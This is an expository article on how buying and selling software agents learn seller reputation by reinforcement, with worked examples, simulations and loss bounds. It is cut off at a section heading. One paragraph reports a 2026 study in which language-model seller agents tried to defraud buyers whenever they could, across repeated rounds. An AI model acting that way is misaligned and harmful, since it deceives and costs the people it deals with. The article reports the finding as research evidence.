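# Learning reputation by reinforcement in repeated trade between self-interested software agents

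## Trading with strangers: the problem and the learning tools

A software trading agent is a program that buys or sells on behalf of a person or a firm. In an open online market, these agents come from many designers, have little information about one another, and usually have to pay before they can inspect what they bought. One way for a buying agent to cope is to learn sellers' reputations by reinforcement. After each purchase, it compares what it received with its requirements, raises or lowers that seller's score, and uses the scores to choose where to buy next. Sellers may also learn which prices and qualities earn them the most. The subject combines the economics of seller reputation with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents improve their choices by trial and error. Its core algorithms for buyers and sellers date from 2002 to 2004, and researchers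 now run comparable markets with agents built on language models.

### The market

The basic market model comes from Tran's *Reputation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Economically-Motivated Agents in Electronic Market Environments* (2004), which describes trade between agents on the internet. A buyer announces to every seller that it needs a certain good, and sellers that stock it reply with a price. The buyer picks a bid, pays, and can see the good's quality only after receiving it. This is a reverse auction, in which the sellers bid and the buyer is the auctioneer. Agents can enter and leave the market freely, sellers can change both quality and price, and some sellers may be dishonest.

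If every seller offered an identical good, a buyer could take the lowest bid without remembering past trades, and competition would push the price down to the production cost of the cheapest sellers. When quality varies and the buyer can't see it until after paying, the lowest bid may be the worst one. Each buyer therefore combines price and quality into a single number, the delivered value (v). For example, a buyer that cares twice as much about quality as about price could use twice the quality minus the price. The buyer then compares v with its demanded value (d), the lowest value it considers satisfactory. The model assumes, fairly generously, that a buyer can judge v correctly once the good arrives.

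Courts are little help here because, as Jøsang and Ismail note in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), it is often unclear which jurisdiction applies to an online sale, and a lawsuit often costs more than the contract was worth. Tran notes that passwords and digital certificates establish who an agent is and what it may do, but not whether it will use that permission well.

Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, puts numbers on the difficulty. A buyer values a product at $25 and the price is $15. Shipping costs the seller $5, and the seller has no other use for the product. An honest trade leaves each side $10 better off. But the buyer pays first, and a seller that cares only about this one sale does better to keep the $15 and ship nothing. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller is honest with probability $p$, and otherwise will cheat. Buying is worthwhile on average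 if

$$10p - 15(1-p) \ge 0,$$

that is, if $p$ is at least 0.6. Below that, a trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen, even when the seller is in fact honest.

### Finding good sellers and keeping sellers good

The buyer in this example doesn't know what kind of seller it faces or what a seller with a choice will decide to do. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) build their survey of the economics, *Seller Reputation*, on the distinction between these two unknowns and illustrate it with a restaurant. The chef's talent is a hidden type. Whether the chef buys fresh or cheap ingredients is hidden effort, which economists usually call hidden action. Most real sellers have both a hidden type and hidden actions.

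When only a seller's type is hidden, a score helps buyers predict quality. Diners learn from past meals how talented a chef is and go elsewhere if the chef is bad, which works just as well if the chef doesn't know about the score. When only effort is hidden, there is no talent to discover, and the score matters because the chef expects future diners to react to it. A learning buyer that silently drops bad sellers can therefore still select well, but it gives a seller a reason to behave well only if the seller can work out, or learn, that its later sales depend on its current quality.

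The online auction site eBay offers some evidence on which job matters more in practice. Until May 2008, sellers there could retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one, which made buyers afraid to complain. eBay then limited sellers to leaving positive ratings or none. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 users from July 2006 to July 2009 and measured the effect with a separate, anonymous star rating that eBay had not changed. Buyer satisfaction rose significantly, but the rate at which sellers left the market did not. The clearer scores therefore seem to have worked mainly by getting existing sellers to try harder, and much less by driving bad ones out. The sample leans towards large, semi-professional sellers and contains no information on who entered the market, so the study cannot rule out that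 the change also affected which sellers joined.

Effort does not always rise, though. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* presents an economic model of eBay in which buyers can observe neither a seller's type nor its effort. The model implies that a seller makes less effort after its first negative rating, because it has less reputation left to protect, and that further negative ratings then arrive faster.

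Agents built on language models also have this problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put such agents into markets for credence goods, such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Seller agents with default or self-interested instructions tried to defraud buyers when they could, and kept trying over repeated rounds. Buyer agents entered whenever prices were low enough, without considering what the seller stood to gain by cheating. Adding reputation had ambiguous effects on honesty. This setting is harder than Tran's, where a buyer at least finds out what it got, so the result is limited evidence against reputation in ordinary trade. It does suggest that a capable model will not necessarily discipline a seller when it has the chance.

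### Trust, rating and public reputation

People conflate trust and reputation in everyday speech. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes them with two ordinary sentences: "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." In the second, the speaker has private knowledge that overrides the general opinion.

Jøsang also distinguishes two kinds of trust. Reliability trust is an estimate of how likely the other party is to perform. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on it in a particular situation, given what is at stake. For the $25 product, a buyer that puts the seller's honesty at 0.7 should buy at $15, where the break-even point is 0.6. At $22 it would gain only $3 from an honest seller and lose $22 to a cheat, so the break-even point rises to 0.88 and the buyer should refuse, even though its estimate of the seller's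 honesty is still 0.7.

A rating (r) is the number that one buyer keeps for one seller, learned from its own trades. In Tran's model it lies between -1 and 1 and starts at 0, which means neither trust nor distrust. A public reputation is a score that many agents can see, built from the reports or judgements of several agents. Some systems are hybrids. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews systems including Sporas, which gives each user one score that everybody sees, and Histos, which computes a different score for each enquirer from the network of ratings around that enquirer.

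Other agents' lies cannot distort a private rating, but private ratings suffer from a lack of data. Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, cites an eBay data set in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded just once in five months. A buyer there could form almost no useful ratings of its own. Private ratings therefore suit repeated trade, where the same two agents meet often enough for one to learn about the other. A public record shows every buyer how a seller has treated others, but buyers in the eBay data left feedback on sellers only about half the time, and 99.1% of it was positive.

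### Reinforcement learning in one example

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some situation takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. It then chooses again in a new situation. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, and nobody tells it which action was right.

Suppose a buyer makes two purchases a month and can choose between sellers A and B. Net of price, goods from B are always worth $5 to the buyer, while goods from A are worth $3 to a new customer but $8 to one that returns within the month, because A treats returning customers better. The buyer starts without any of this information.

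It begins by expecting $7 from B. This expectation is a value estimate (f). It buys from B, gets $5, and corrects the estimate by part of the surprise:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha\,(\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate}).$$

The learning rate (α) sets how far the estimate moves towards each new result. If the estimate is 7 and each purchase yields 5, then with α = 0.5 the estimate falls to 6 after one purchase and 5.5 after two. With α = 0.1 it falls only to 6.8 after the first purchase. With α = 1 it reaches 5 at once, but it would also move all the way to any one unusual result.

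A buyer that always chooses the seller with the highest estimate can get stuck. After one visit to A that yields $3, it never returns to A. The remedy is exploration, in which the buyer occasionally tries a seller that does not look best in order to learn about it. A common method is to choose a seller at random with a probability that starts high and declines as the buyer gains experience.

So far the buyer has counted only the immediate reward from each purchase. To recognize the advantage of A, it must also count the later rewards that a purchase makes possible. The discount factor (γ) is the value of a reward one step later, as a fraction of the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a month that starts and continues with A is worth 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, compared with 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 for B. With γ = 0.5, the values are 7 and 7.5, so B is better. The two are equal when γ = 2/3.

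Q-learning is a method for finding such values from experience, without a description of the market. The agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After taking the action it receives a reward $R$, arrives in a new situation $s'$, and updates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The bracket is again a surprise, but the outcome now includes the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the buyer has learned that returning to A is worth 8 and that opening the month with B is worth 9.5, but still values opening with A at 3. It opens with A and receives $3, and its best next purchase is then worth 8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the outcome is 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, so the value of opening with A rises halfway from 3 to 10.2, to 6.6. Three more tries raise it to 8.4, 9.3 and 9.75. A overtakes B only on the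 fourth try, and until then the buyer opens with A only when it explores.

A learner that judges opening purchases by their immediate outcome values A at 3 and B at 5 however many times it tries them, so it keeps choosing B and earns $10 a month instead of $11.

Something similar holds for the trade with the unknown seller. Tadelis lets the same pair meet a second time, and supposes pessimistically that a dishonest seller always cheats. If the buyer meets an honest seller it can go back for another $10, and if not it loses $15 once and stays away. The first purchase is then worthwhile when

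$$p\,(10 + 10\gamma) - 15(1-p) \ge 0.$$

For a buyer that values the future almost as much as the present, this holds for $p$ as low as 3/7, or about 0.43, compared with 0.6 for a single trade. At $p$ = 0.5, the first purchase by itself loses $2.50 on average, but it is still worth making because of what the buyer learns from it.

A good deal of work on learned reputation uses the name reinforcement learning for methods that handle only immediate reward, not delayed reward. Tran explains Q-learning, but his own agents do not use it. His buyer corrects its value estimate by α(v - f), and his seller corrects its expected profit in the same way, using price minus cost if it made the sale and zero if it did not. Neither rule contains γ or a next situation. Such a seller can learn that a bid of $4 tends to lose, but it cannot learn from this update that a shoddy delivery today will reduce its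 orders next month. The lost orders show up in later auctions, where the rule lowers the expected profit for the prices it bid there. Any account of how honesty might become profitable for a learning seller must include delayed reward.

### Counting past ratings instead

A much simpler way to score a seller is to count ratings. eBay's headline figure is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. This rewards volume, so a seller with 100 positive and 40 negative ratings scores 60, while one with 50 positive and no negative ratings scores 50.

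Jøsang and Ismail proposed the beta reputation score to put the counting on a statistical footing. It treats each trade as a draw with some fixed but unknown chance of going well, and starts from the view that every value of that chance is equally likely. After $g$ good trades and $b$ bad ones, the expected chance that the next goes well is

$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

With no history, this gives 0.5. Seven good trades and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8. The two eBay sellers above score 0.71 and 0.98, which is surely the right order. The name comes from the beta distribution, the curve that describes how likely each possible value of the chance is. The score is the curve's average, and the curve's spread shows how uncertain that score is. A record of 79 good trades and 19 bad also gives 0.8, but with a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with about 0.12 for seven good and one bad.

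The experience of several buyers can be combined by adding up their counts, provided that no trade is counted twice. The formula can therefore produce a private or a public score, depending on whose evidence is used. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) uses it for both. In that paper, an agent's private reputation with another agent reflects how often the two have agreed about third parties, and its public reputation reflects how often its advice has matched the majority.

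Counting good and bad trades is arithmetically similar to reinforcement learning. If a good trade counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, each new trade moves the beta score by 1/(n+3) of the difference between the trade's value and the current score, where n is the number of previous trades. This is the update rule from the example, with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence accumulates. After the record of seven good trades and one bad one, another bad trade lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.73, whereas a fixed α of 0.5 would lower it to 0.4.

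The beta score does not tell a buyer how to act. A seller with a score of 0.8 is worth buying from at $15 but not at $22, and the formula does not set that cutoff or determine when to try a new seller. It also assumes that a seller's chance of producing a good outcome stays the same from one step to the next, as Liu (2018) states explicitly in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*. This assumption suits a seller with a fixed hidden type but not one that chooses its effort, since that seller may decide its score of 0.8 is high enough to risk a bad delivery.

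## How a buyer learns a rating from each trade

Tran and Cohen, in *A Learning Algorithm for Agents in Electronic Marketplaces* (2002), described a buying agent that learns from each purchase. Unlike the beta score, it also decides whom to buy from and when to try a new seller. They revised it in *The Advantages of Designing Adaptive Business Agents Using Reputation Modeling* (2004), mainly by adding a blacklist and changing how much one trade changes a rating. The agent relies only on its own purchases, not other buyers' opinions.

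### One purchase, step by step

The buyer keeps one rating (r) for each seller, covering everything it has bought from that seller. It also keeps a separate value estimate (f) for each combination of good, price and seller. A seller is reputable if its rating is at or above the reputable threshold (H), blacklisted if its rating is at or below the blacklist threshold (L), and undecided otherwise. New sellers start with a rating of 0, so they are undecided.

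A purchase in the 2004 version goes as follows:

1. The buyer announces what it needs and collects price bids.
2. With a certain probability it explores, which means picking at random any seller that is not on the blacklist. Otherwise it picks the reputable seller with the highest f at the price quoted. If no reputable seller has bid, it picks the undecided seller with the highest f.
3. It pays, inspects the good and works out the delivered value (v).
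4. It corrects the value estimate: $f \leftarrow f + \alpha(v - f)$.
5. It compares v with the demanded value (d). If v is at least d, the rating goes up, and otherwise it goes down.
6. It checks the new rating against H and L and moves the seller to another group if necessary.

Tran and Cohen write the rating update as four separate cases, but they all reduce to one line:

$$r \leftarrow r + k\,(1-|r|).$$

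Here k is positive after a satisfactory purchase and negative after an unsatisfactory one. It took one of two constant values in the 2002 version, but in 2004 it became proportional to the surplus or shortfall in value, with shortfalls multiplied by the penalty factor (λ). The term 1 - |r| makes the rating change quickly for a little-known seller and slowly for one whose rating is near 1 or -1. If k is 0.2 for a good delivery and -0.4 for a bad one, a new seller's rating rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over three good deliveries, or falls to -0.4, -0.64 and -0.78 over three bad ones.

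The exploration probability and the learning rate (α) both start at 1 and decrease over time to a minimum. So at first every purchase is random, and each result completely replaces the old estimate. This makes sense because the initial estimates are arbitrary. Later, the buyer mostly returns to sellers it knows, and no single purchase changes an estimate much.

Tran says the floor for exploration can be as high as 0.3 in a market where new sellers often arrive, and 0.05 to 0.10 where they rarely do. A moderately strict buyer might set H at 0.5. Tran recommends an L between -0.9 and -0.7, which is low because the buyer never returns to a blacklisted seller and so can't correct a mistake. To find d, the buyer applies its value formula to the lowest quality it would accept and the highest price it would pay for that quality.

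### The published example, continued with a bad delivery

Tran and Cohen illustrate the method with six sellers. The buyer calculates value as v = 2.5 × quality - price and demands a value of 6.10. It uses H = 0.4, α = 0.8 and the constant steps above, 0.2 and -0.4. In his thesis, Tran repeats the example with a blacklist threshold of -0.8.

| Seller | Rating (r) | Price bid | Value estimate (f) |
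|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 6.65 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 5.20 |

Sellers 1, 2 and 3 are reputable. Seller 2 doesn't have the best rating, and no seller charges more, but it has the highest value estimate and so it gets the order. The good turns out to have a quality of 5, which gives v = 12.5 - 5 = 7.5. The buyer updates both numbers:

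$$f = 7.25 + 0.8\,(7.5 - 7.25) = 7.45$$

$$r = 0.45 + 0.2\,(1 - 0.45) = 0.56$$

The published example stops there. Suppose that seller 2 wins the next order at the same price and delivers a quality of only 3. The delivered value is 7.5 - 5 = 2.5, far below the 6.10 that the buyer demands:

$$f = 7.45 + 0.8\,(2.5 - 7.45) = 3.49$$

$$r = 0.56 - 0.4\,(1 - 0.56) = 0.384$$

The rating is now just under 0.4, so seller 2 drops into the undecided group and the next order goes to seller 3. As long as seller 1 or seller 3 keeps bidding, seller 2 can get another order only through exploration. If the buyer explores in 10% of auctions and picks among six sellers, seller 2 waits 60 auctions on average.

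When the buyer next buys from seller 2, another good of quality 5 would raise the estimate to 6.70 and the rating to 0.51. Seller 2 would then be reputable again and, if nothing else had changed, very slightly ahead of seller 3. With these settings, a seller can regain its reputation quickly, but the buyer seldom gives it an opportunity to do so.

### Where the rating rule comes from

The rating rule adapts one from Yu and Singh (2000), *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, which they intended for communities where software assistants answer questions for one another's users or refer them to somebody who can. Each agent rates others between -1 and 1, starting from 0. Cooperation counts as positive evidence and defection as negative, and two thresholds determine when the agent trusts or mistrusts a partner.

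Yu and Singh wanted reputations to be "hard to build up, but easy to tear down", so they made negative evidence larger than positive evidence. They were reacting partly to an earlier model by Marsh, in which an agent could cheat a sizable fraction of the time while its reputation kept rising.

Tran and Cohen kept the scale, the thresholds and the heavier weight on bad news. They dropped the referrals, and they replaced cooperation with a test that suits a market, namely whether v reaches d. They also changed the arithmetic for mixed evidence. If new evidence e points the same way as the existing rating, both rules add e(1 - |r|). If it points the other way, Yu and Singh's rule gives

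$$\frac{r+e}{1-\min(|r|,|e|)}.$$

For seller 2's bad delivery, this gives a new rating of (0.56 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4), or 0.27, compared with 0.38 under Tran and Cohen's rule. Seller 2 would then need three good deliveries instead of two to get back above 0.56.

The difference matters more for a seller that cheats regularly. Suppose a new seller repeatedly makes two good deliveries and then a bad one. Under Yu and Singh's rule, with steps of 0.2 and -0.4, its rating goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and -0.06 in the first round, and each later round ends lower than the one before. Under Tran and Cohen's rule, the rating is 0.10 after the first round, 0.20 after the second and 0.42 after the fifth. By then the seller has cheated on five of fifteen sales and is still reputable immediately after cheating. Tran and Cohen's simpler rule therefore brings back some of the problem that Yu and Singh set out to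 remove, at least when the steps are constant.

The order of deliveries can also affect the rating. One good and one bad delivery give -0.25 under Yu and Singh's rule in either order. Under Tran and Cohen's rule, they give -0.12 if the good delivery comes first and -0.28 if the bad one does, because the first trade counts in full and the second only in part. Tran and Cohen's rule therefore favours a seller that delivers well before it cheats.

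Tran had a different criticism of the original rule, that its constant steps ignore how bad a delivery was. In the example, a good of quality 4.4 would have given seller 2 a delivered value of 6.0, only 0.1 less than the buyer demanded, but it would have lowered the rating to 0.384, just as the good of quality 3 did. The proportional steps of 2004 deal with this. They also make it harder to profit from the cheating pattern above when the bad deliveries are very bad, but not when they fall only slightly short.

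### Why the buyer keeps two numbers

The value estimate is for a single offer, while the rating reflects the seller's record of meeting the buyer's minimum. In the example, a buyer that used only the rating would have chosen seller 3, with an expected value of 6.65, even though another reputable seller's offer had an expected value of 7.25.

A buyer keeps a separate estimate for each price, so if it used only the estimate, seller 2 could escape the record of its bad delivery by asking 4.75 next time instead of 5. The rating applies at every price and to every good the seller offers.

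The buyer also needs a standard that doesn't depend on what it has come to expect. According to Tran, an early version raised the rating whenever v was at least as high as f. A seller that always delivered the same poor value met the buyer's low expectations, and could join the reputable group without ever satisfying the buyer. Comparing v with d solved this. If seller 4 keeps delivering a value of 5.50, the buyer's estimate stays the same while the seller's rating falls.

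A promising newcomer can also have a high estimate but a low rating. Suppose that, before seller 2's bad delivery, the buyer explores and tries seller 6, which supplies a quality of 4.8 at a price of 3.5, for a delivered value of 8.5. Seller 6's estimate rises from 5.20 to 7.84, the highest of any seller, but its rating rises only from 0.20 to 0.36. The buyer therefore keeps buying from seller 2 until it happens to try seller 6 again while exploring, and may miss a better offer many times. This is a drawback of being careful, but the buyer has reason for caution because a cheat that opens with one excellent delivery would look the same.

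A seller can also have a good rating and a poor estimate. This can happen to a perfectly honest seller that charges too much, or to the seller that cheats on every third sale. With α at 0.8, each bad delivery sharply lowers the cheat's estimate, so the buyer is likely to turn to another reputable seller even though the cheat's rating is still above H.

Like the value estimate, the rating does not account for delayed reward. This makes the buyer's method similar to those for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and its choices do not affect their later payoffs. Tran and Cohen's buyer treats sellers as these options and also uses the ratings to filter them.

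Sellers in this market may cut quality after a run of successful sales and raise it after a run of failures, so the market isn't quite a bandit problem. A buyer that returns to the same seller ten times in a row could cause a drop in quality. The buyer would notice the drop, but its update gives it no way to connect the drop with its earlier purchases.

### How the buyer did in simulated markets

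Tran and Cohen tested the 2004 version in a simulated market with 32 sellers and 40 buyers. There were four groups of eight sellers:

- sellers whose quality varied at random between 32 and 42;
- cheats, which attracted buyers with a quality of 45 and then delivered 1;
- sellers with a fixed quality of 40;
- sellers that started at 38 but could improve to 45.

Half the buyers used the new method. The other half used a 1990s method by Vidal and Durfee, in which a buyer remembers the last 50 qualities it received from each seller and predicts the next from their frequencies. All the buyers valued a good at three times its quality minus its price, and those using the new method demanded a value of at least 80. A good cost as much to produce as its quality, so a seller selling at cost needed a quality of at least 40 to satisfy them. The buyers using the new method set H at 0.5 and L at -0.9,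 and reduced both exploration and the learning rate from 1 to 0.1.

The results are averages over 100 runs of 5,000 auctions. The new buyers obtained a value approaching 90, the most that any seller in this market could offer without making a loss. The other buyers reached only about 80, which is what the fixed-quality sellers could offer. They had tried the improving sellers, but poor early purchases kept their predictions for those sellers low. The new method also ran faster, since it usually compares only the reputable sellers and does not work through every possible quality for each one.

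This is a clear win, but the ratings may not be responsible for it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a purchase made ten purchases ago has about a third of the influence of the latest one, whereas the rival method gives all 50 remembered purchases equal weight. The new buyer also keeps a separate estimate for each price, so a seller's earlier cheap goods don't lower the estimate for its better, more expensive ones. Either difference could help a buyer discover improving sellers without ratings.

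A second experiment better isolates the effect of the ratings. Tran and Cohen, in *Improving User Satisfaction in Agent-Based Electronic Marketplaces by Reputation Modelling* (2004), simulated 160 sellers and 120 buyers. Half the buyers used the full method, and the other half learned value estimates but kept no ratings. The sellers were in groups of 40, similar to the groups in the first experiment. The table gives the average number of purchases a buyer made from each group in 5,000 auctions.

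| Group of sellers | Buyer with estimates only | Buyer with estimates and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random quality, 32 to 42 | 937 | 622 |
| Cheats, 45 and then 1 | 650 | 160 |
| Fixed quality of 39 | 1,196 | 790 |
| Start at 39 and can improve | 2,217 | 3,428 |

Even without ratings, the buyers found the improving sellers and bought from them more than from any other group. This supports the suspicion that Vidal and Durfee's buyers lost the first contest because of their long memory. Tran reports that ratings still raised the average delivered value in this market from 92.2 to 102.0, or by about 11%. The gain was smaller in markets with only eight sellers and four buyers, at 4.7% when half the sellers were cheats and 2.7% when half varied their quality at random.

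In the published settings, the exploration probability started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.9997 at each reduction. If it fell at every auction, about 2,590 of the 5,000 purchases were random. A quarter of the sellers were cheats, so random choice alone would have sent a buyer without ratings to cheats about 648 times. The actual figure was 650. The value estimate was therefore already enough to keep buyers away from cheats when they chose deliberately. Almost all the damage came from exploration, and the blacklist reduced it by removing known cheats from the sellers that a buyer might try at random.

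Tran and Cohen's earlier version used H to give priority to reputable sellers but had no blacklist. In a large market, cheats kept profiting from such a buyer through all 5,000 auctions. The buyer had their records and avoided them when choosing on merit, but it sometimes picked one at random and lost again. Tran and Cohen added the threshold L for this reason. In the same market, the cheats' profit from a buyer with a blacklist fell to zero after about 2,700 auctions.

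The remaining 160 purchases average four from each of the 40 cheats. Since these buyers don't communicate, each of the 60 had to learn about every cheat separately.

The simulated cheats were fairly easy to catch. When they cheated, they delivered a quality of 1 to buyers that needed about 40. With the first experiment's settings, one such delivery at a price of 45 is enough to put a new seller on the blacklist. A seller that fell only slightly short would take much longer to be blacklisted. The cheats also followed a fixed script even when they lost customers, and they never returned under a new name. The buyers judged every good without error. The experiments compared the buyer only with simplified versions of itself and with Vidal and Durfee's method. They are good evidence that a blacklist makes exploration safer against crude cheating, but they provide little evidence about sellers that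 adapt.

### Adding delivery time and other buyers' opinions

Roozmand, Nematbakhsh and Baraani (2007), in *An Electronic Marketplace Based on Reputation and Learning*, extended the approach to delivery time. Their buyers learn separate reputations for each seller's quality, price and delivery time, and buyers can differ in how they prioritise these. Sellers also rate buyers by how profitable they have been and consider discounts for the best ones. In a large simulated market, agents that modelled reputation this way obtained more satisfaction than agents that used reinforcement learning alone.

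Tran had suggested a simpler way to include delivery, by treating quality as a weighted sum of features such as punctuality and technical support. This needs only one rating, but it lets an excellent product make up for arriving late. Separate reputations distinguish a slow seller with good products from a quick seller with mediocre ones, which helps a buyer that is only sometimes in a hurry. But the buyer then has more to learn about each seller from the same number of purchases.

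Another extension is to let buyers share what they know. Tran and Cohen left this for future work but expected it to especially help new buyers, which could use other buyers' experience instead of going through several trials themselves. They also pointed out that a buyer that consults nobody does not have to wait for replies.

Yu and Singh had already developed a way for buyers to share ratings with each other through advisors, which are other buyers that report on their experience. If a buyer rates an advisor at 0.5, and the advisor rates a seller at 0.6, the buyer multiplies the two and counts the report as 0.3. If either rating is negative, the result is negative. The buyer accepts reports only from advisors it rates above zero, and counts each advisor once, even if several chains of referrals lead to it. It then averages the reports and combines the average with its own rating of the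 seller, much as if the average were new evidence from a trade.

Agents in this system also gossip. An agent that meets a bad partner tells its neighbours without being asked, and they adjust their own ratings according to how much they trust the source. In the market with 40 cheats, a few such warnings could help a buyer avoid many of the 160 bad purchases, if its neighbours told the truth.

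## How heavily a bad trade should count

Tran and Cohen made a shortfall in value count for more than an equal surplus because, like Yu and Singh, they wanted reputation to be harder to earn than to lose. Several arguments support that view, but they do not all support the same rule.

### Reasons to give bad trades more weight

One argument for counting a bad trade more heavily is that a buyer can lose more than it can gain. In the market that Tran and Cohen simulated, the worst possible delivery was worth 126 less than the buyer demanded, and the best was worth only 66 more. This justifies changing the rating in proportion to the value gained or lost, but it gives no reason to count a shortfall of 10 more heavily than a surplus of 10.

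A better argument for counting bad trades heavily is that they are stronger evidence than good ones. A cheat has to make some good deliveries to attract customers, so the buyer learns little about the seller from a good delivery. Suppose honest sellers fail on 5% of deliveries and cheats fail on 50%. A cheat is then ten times as likely to produce a bad delivery, and it takes between three and four good deliveries to cancel out that evidence. If honest sellers fail on 30% of deliveries, it takes between one and two. The right weight therefore depends on how often honest sellers fail.

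A seller that can easily restore its rating can cheat, make amends and cheat again. The penalty should therefore be heavy enough that the seller, in making amends, gives the buyer more than it took by cheating. Tran expressed this as a condition on the penalty factor (λ).

People seem to react more strongly to bad news than to good news. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites social psychology research finding that trust is easier to destroy than to create, though the effect depends on prior attitudes and disappears under some conditions. It also cites evidence from eBay that a seller's sales drop sharply after its first negative rating. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a test platform for learning agents that both cooperate and compete, copies this tendency by making trust fall three times as fast as it rises. But people may be overreacting, so their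 behavior is weak evidence for how a buying agent should react.

### The proportional rule

The rating update is still $r \leftarrow r + k(1-|r|)$. In the 2004 version, the step k depends on the difference between the delivered value (v) and the demanded value (d), as a fraction of the range of possible values, $\Delta = v_{max} - v_{min}$:

$$k = \begin{cases} \max\left(\dfrac{v-d}{\Delta},\ k_{min}\right) & \text{if } v \ge d \\[2ex] \lambda\,\dfrac{v-d}{\Delta} & \text{if } v < d \end{cases}$$

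The minimum increase, $k_{min}$, ensures that a seller's rating still rises a little when the seller exactly meets the buyer's demand. If a penalty would take the rating to -1 or lower, the buyer sets the rating to the blacklist threshold (L), which bans the seller.

In Tran and Cohen's simulation, quality and price both ran from 1 to 49. The buyer valued a delivery at three times its quality, minus its price, so values could range from -46 to 146, which makes Δ 192. The buyer's settings were d = 80, H = 0.5 and L = -0.9, as before, with λ = 3 and $k_{min}$ = 0.005. A delivery worth 90 raises a new seller's rating from 0 to 0.05, while one worth 70 lowers it to -0.16. The best possible delivery gives a step of 0.34 and the worst a step of -1.97, which is enough to ban a new seller immediately.

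### When repairing a rating repays the buyer

Suppose that a seller with a positive rating makes a delivery that falls short of d by x, and that its rating stays above zero. The penalty widens the gap between the rating and 1:

$$1 - r_{new} = (1-r)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda x}{\Delta}\right).$$

A later delivery with a surplus of y narrows the gap by a factor of 1 - y/Δ. To restore the old rating exactly, the two factors must multiply to 1, which gives

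$$y = \frac{\lambda x}{1 + \lambda x/\Delta}.$$

The buyer comes out ahead if y is greater than x. This requires λ to be greater than 1 + λx/Δ, or, rearranged,

$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta - x}.$$

The condition is strictest for the worst delivery, where x is d - v_min. The denominator is then v_max - d, so a λ that works for every possible shortfall must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{v_{max}-v_{min}}{v_{max}-d}.$$

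With the 2004 settings, this is 192/66, or about 2.91, just below the 3 that Tran and Cohen chose. Tran shows that the same condition is enough when the rating is already negative or falls below zero. He calls a buyer that meets it "cautious".

The proof has the seller restore its rating in a single delivery, which is not always possible. Making up for the worst delivery this way would take a surplus of 127, and the largest available is 66. The result still holds, because spreading the repair over several deliveries takes a larger total surplus. Each good delivery narrows the gap, so the next one has less effect. A seller that makes the worst delivery at a rating of 0.9 needs at least three good ones to recover, with a total surplus of at least 174. The buyer lost 126 on the bad delivery, so it ends up at least 48 ahead. With λ = 1, two good deliveries with a total surplus of 81 would be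 enough, and the buyer would end up 45 behind.

So there is a good reason to set λ above 1, even when the rule already accounts for the size of each loss. But "ahead" here means only that the buyer has received more than d on average. If another seller would have supplied a value of 90 every time, the buyer may still have done badly by staying.

### A ceiling on the buyer's loss

Tran's second result limits how much a cautious buyer can lose to one seller in total. If every repair leaves the buyer better off, a seller does the most damage by never making one. It starts from 0 and keeps delivering less than d until the buyer bans it.

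As the rating falls from 0 to L, the term 1 - |r| shrinks from 1 to 1 + L. A shortfall of x therefore lowers the rating by at least (1 + L)λx/Δ. The rating can fall by at most |L| before the ban, so the shortfalls up to that point add up to less than

$$\frac{|L|\,\Delta}{(1+L)\,\lambda} < \frac{|L|\,(v_{max}-d)}{1+L}.$$

The second expression comes from substituting the smallest λ that a cautious buyer may use. Just before the ban, the seller can make one last delivery of the worst kind, which adds at most d - v_min. The ceiling is therefore

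$$\frac{|L|\,(v_{max}-d)}{1+L} + (d - v_{min}).$$

With the 2004 settings, this is 594 + 126 = 720. Using the actual λ of 3 in the first expression lowers it to 702. That is still too high, because it treats every penalty as if the rating were already close to L. A seller that always delivers less than d can make this buyer lose about 273 at most, through many tiny shortfalls totaling 147 and then one delivery of the worst kind.

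Both results depend on how demanding the buyer is:

| Demanded value (d) | λ must exceed | Ceiling on loss, with L = -0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 960 |
| 80 | 2.9 | 720 |
| 110 | 5.3 | 480 |
| 130 | 12.0 | 320 |

The right factor therefore depends on what the buyer demands. In this market, a factor of 3 suits a buyer that demands 80, but would be too low for one that demands 110.

Tran (2009), in *Protecting buying agents in e-marketplaces by direct experience trust modelling*, gives the example of a buyer that demands the midpoint of the range and sets L at -0.8. The ceiling on losses is then five times the largest loss possible in one trade, and he describes this as no more than five disappointing transactions. That is true only if each of them causes the largest possible loss. With the 2004 settings, a seller that falls short by 1 every time can make 147 bad deliveries before the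 buyer bans it. The total loss is still small, but a user who reads the ceiling as a limit on the number of bad purchases would be surprised.

### Strong ratings are hard to lose

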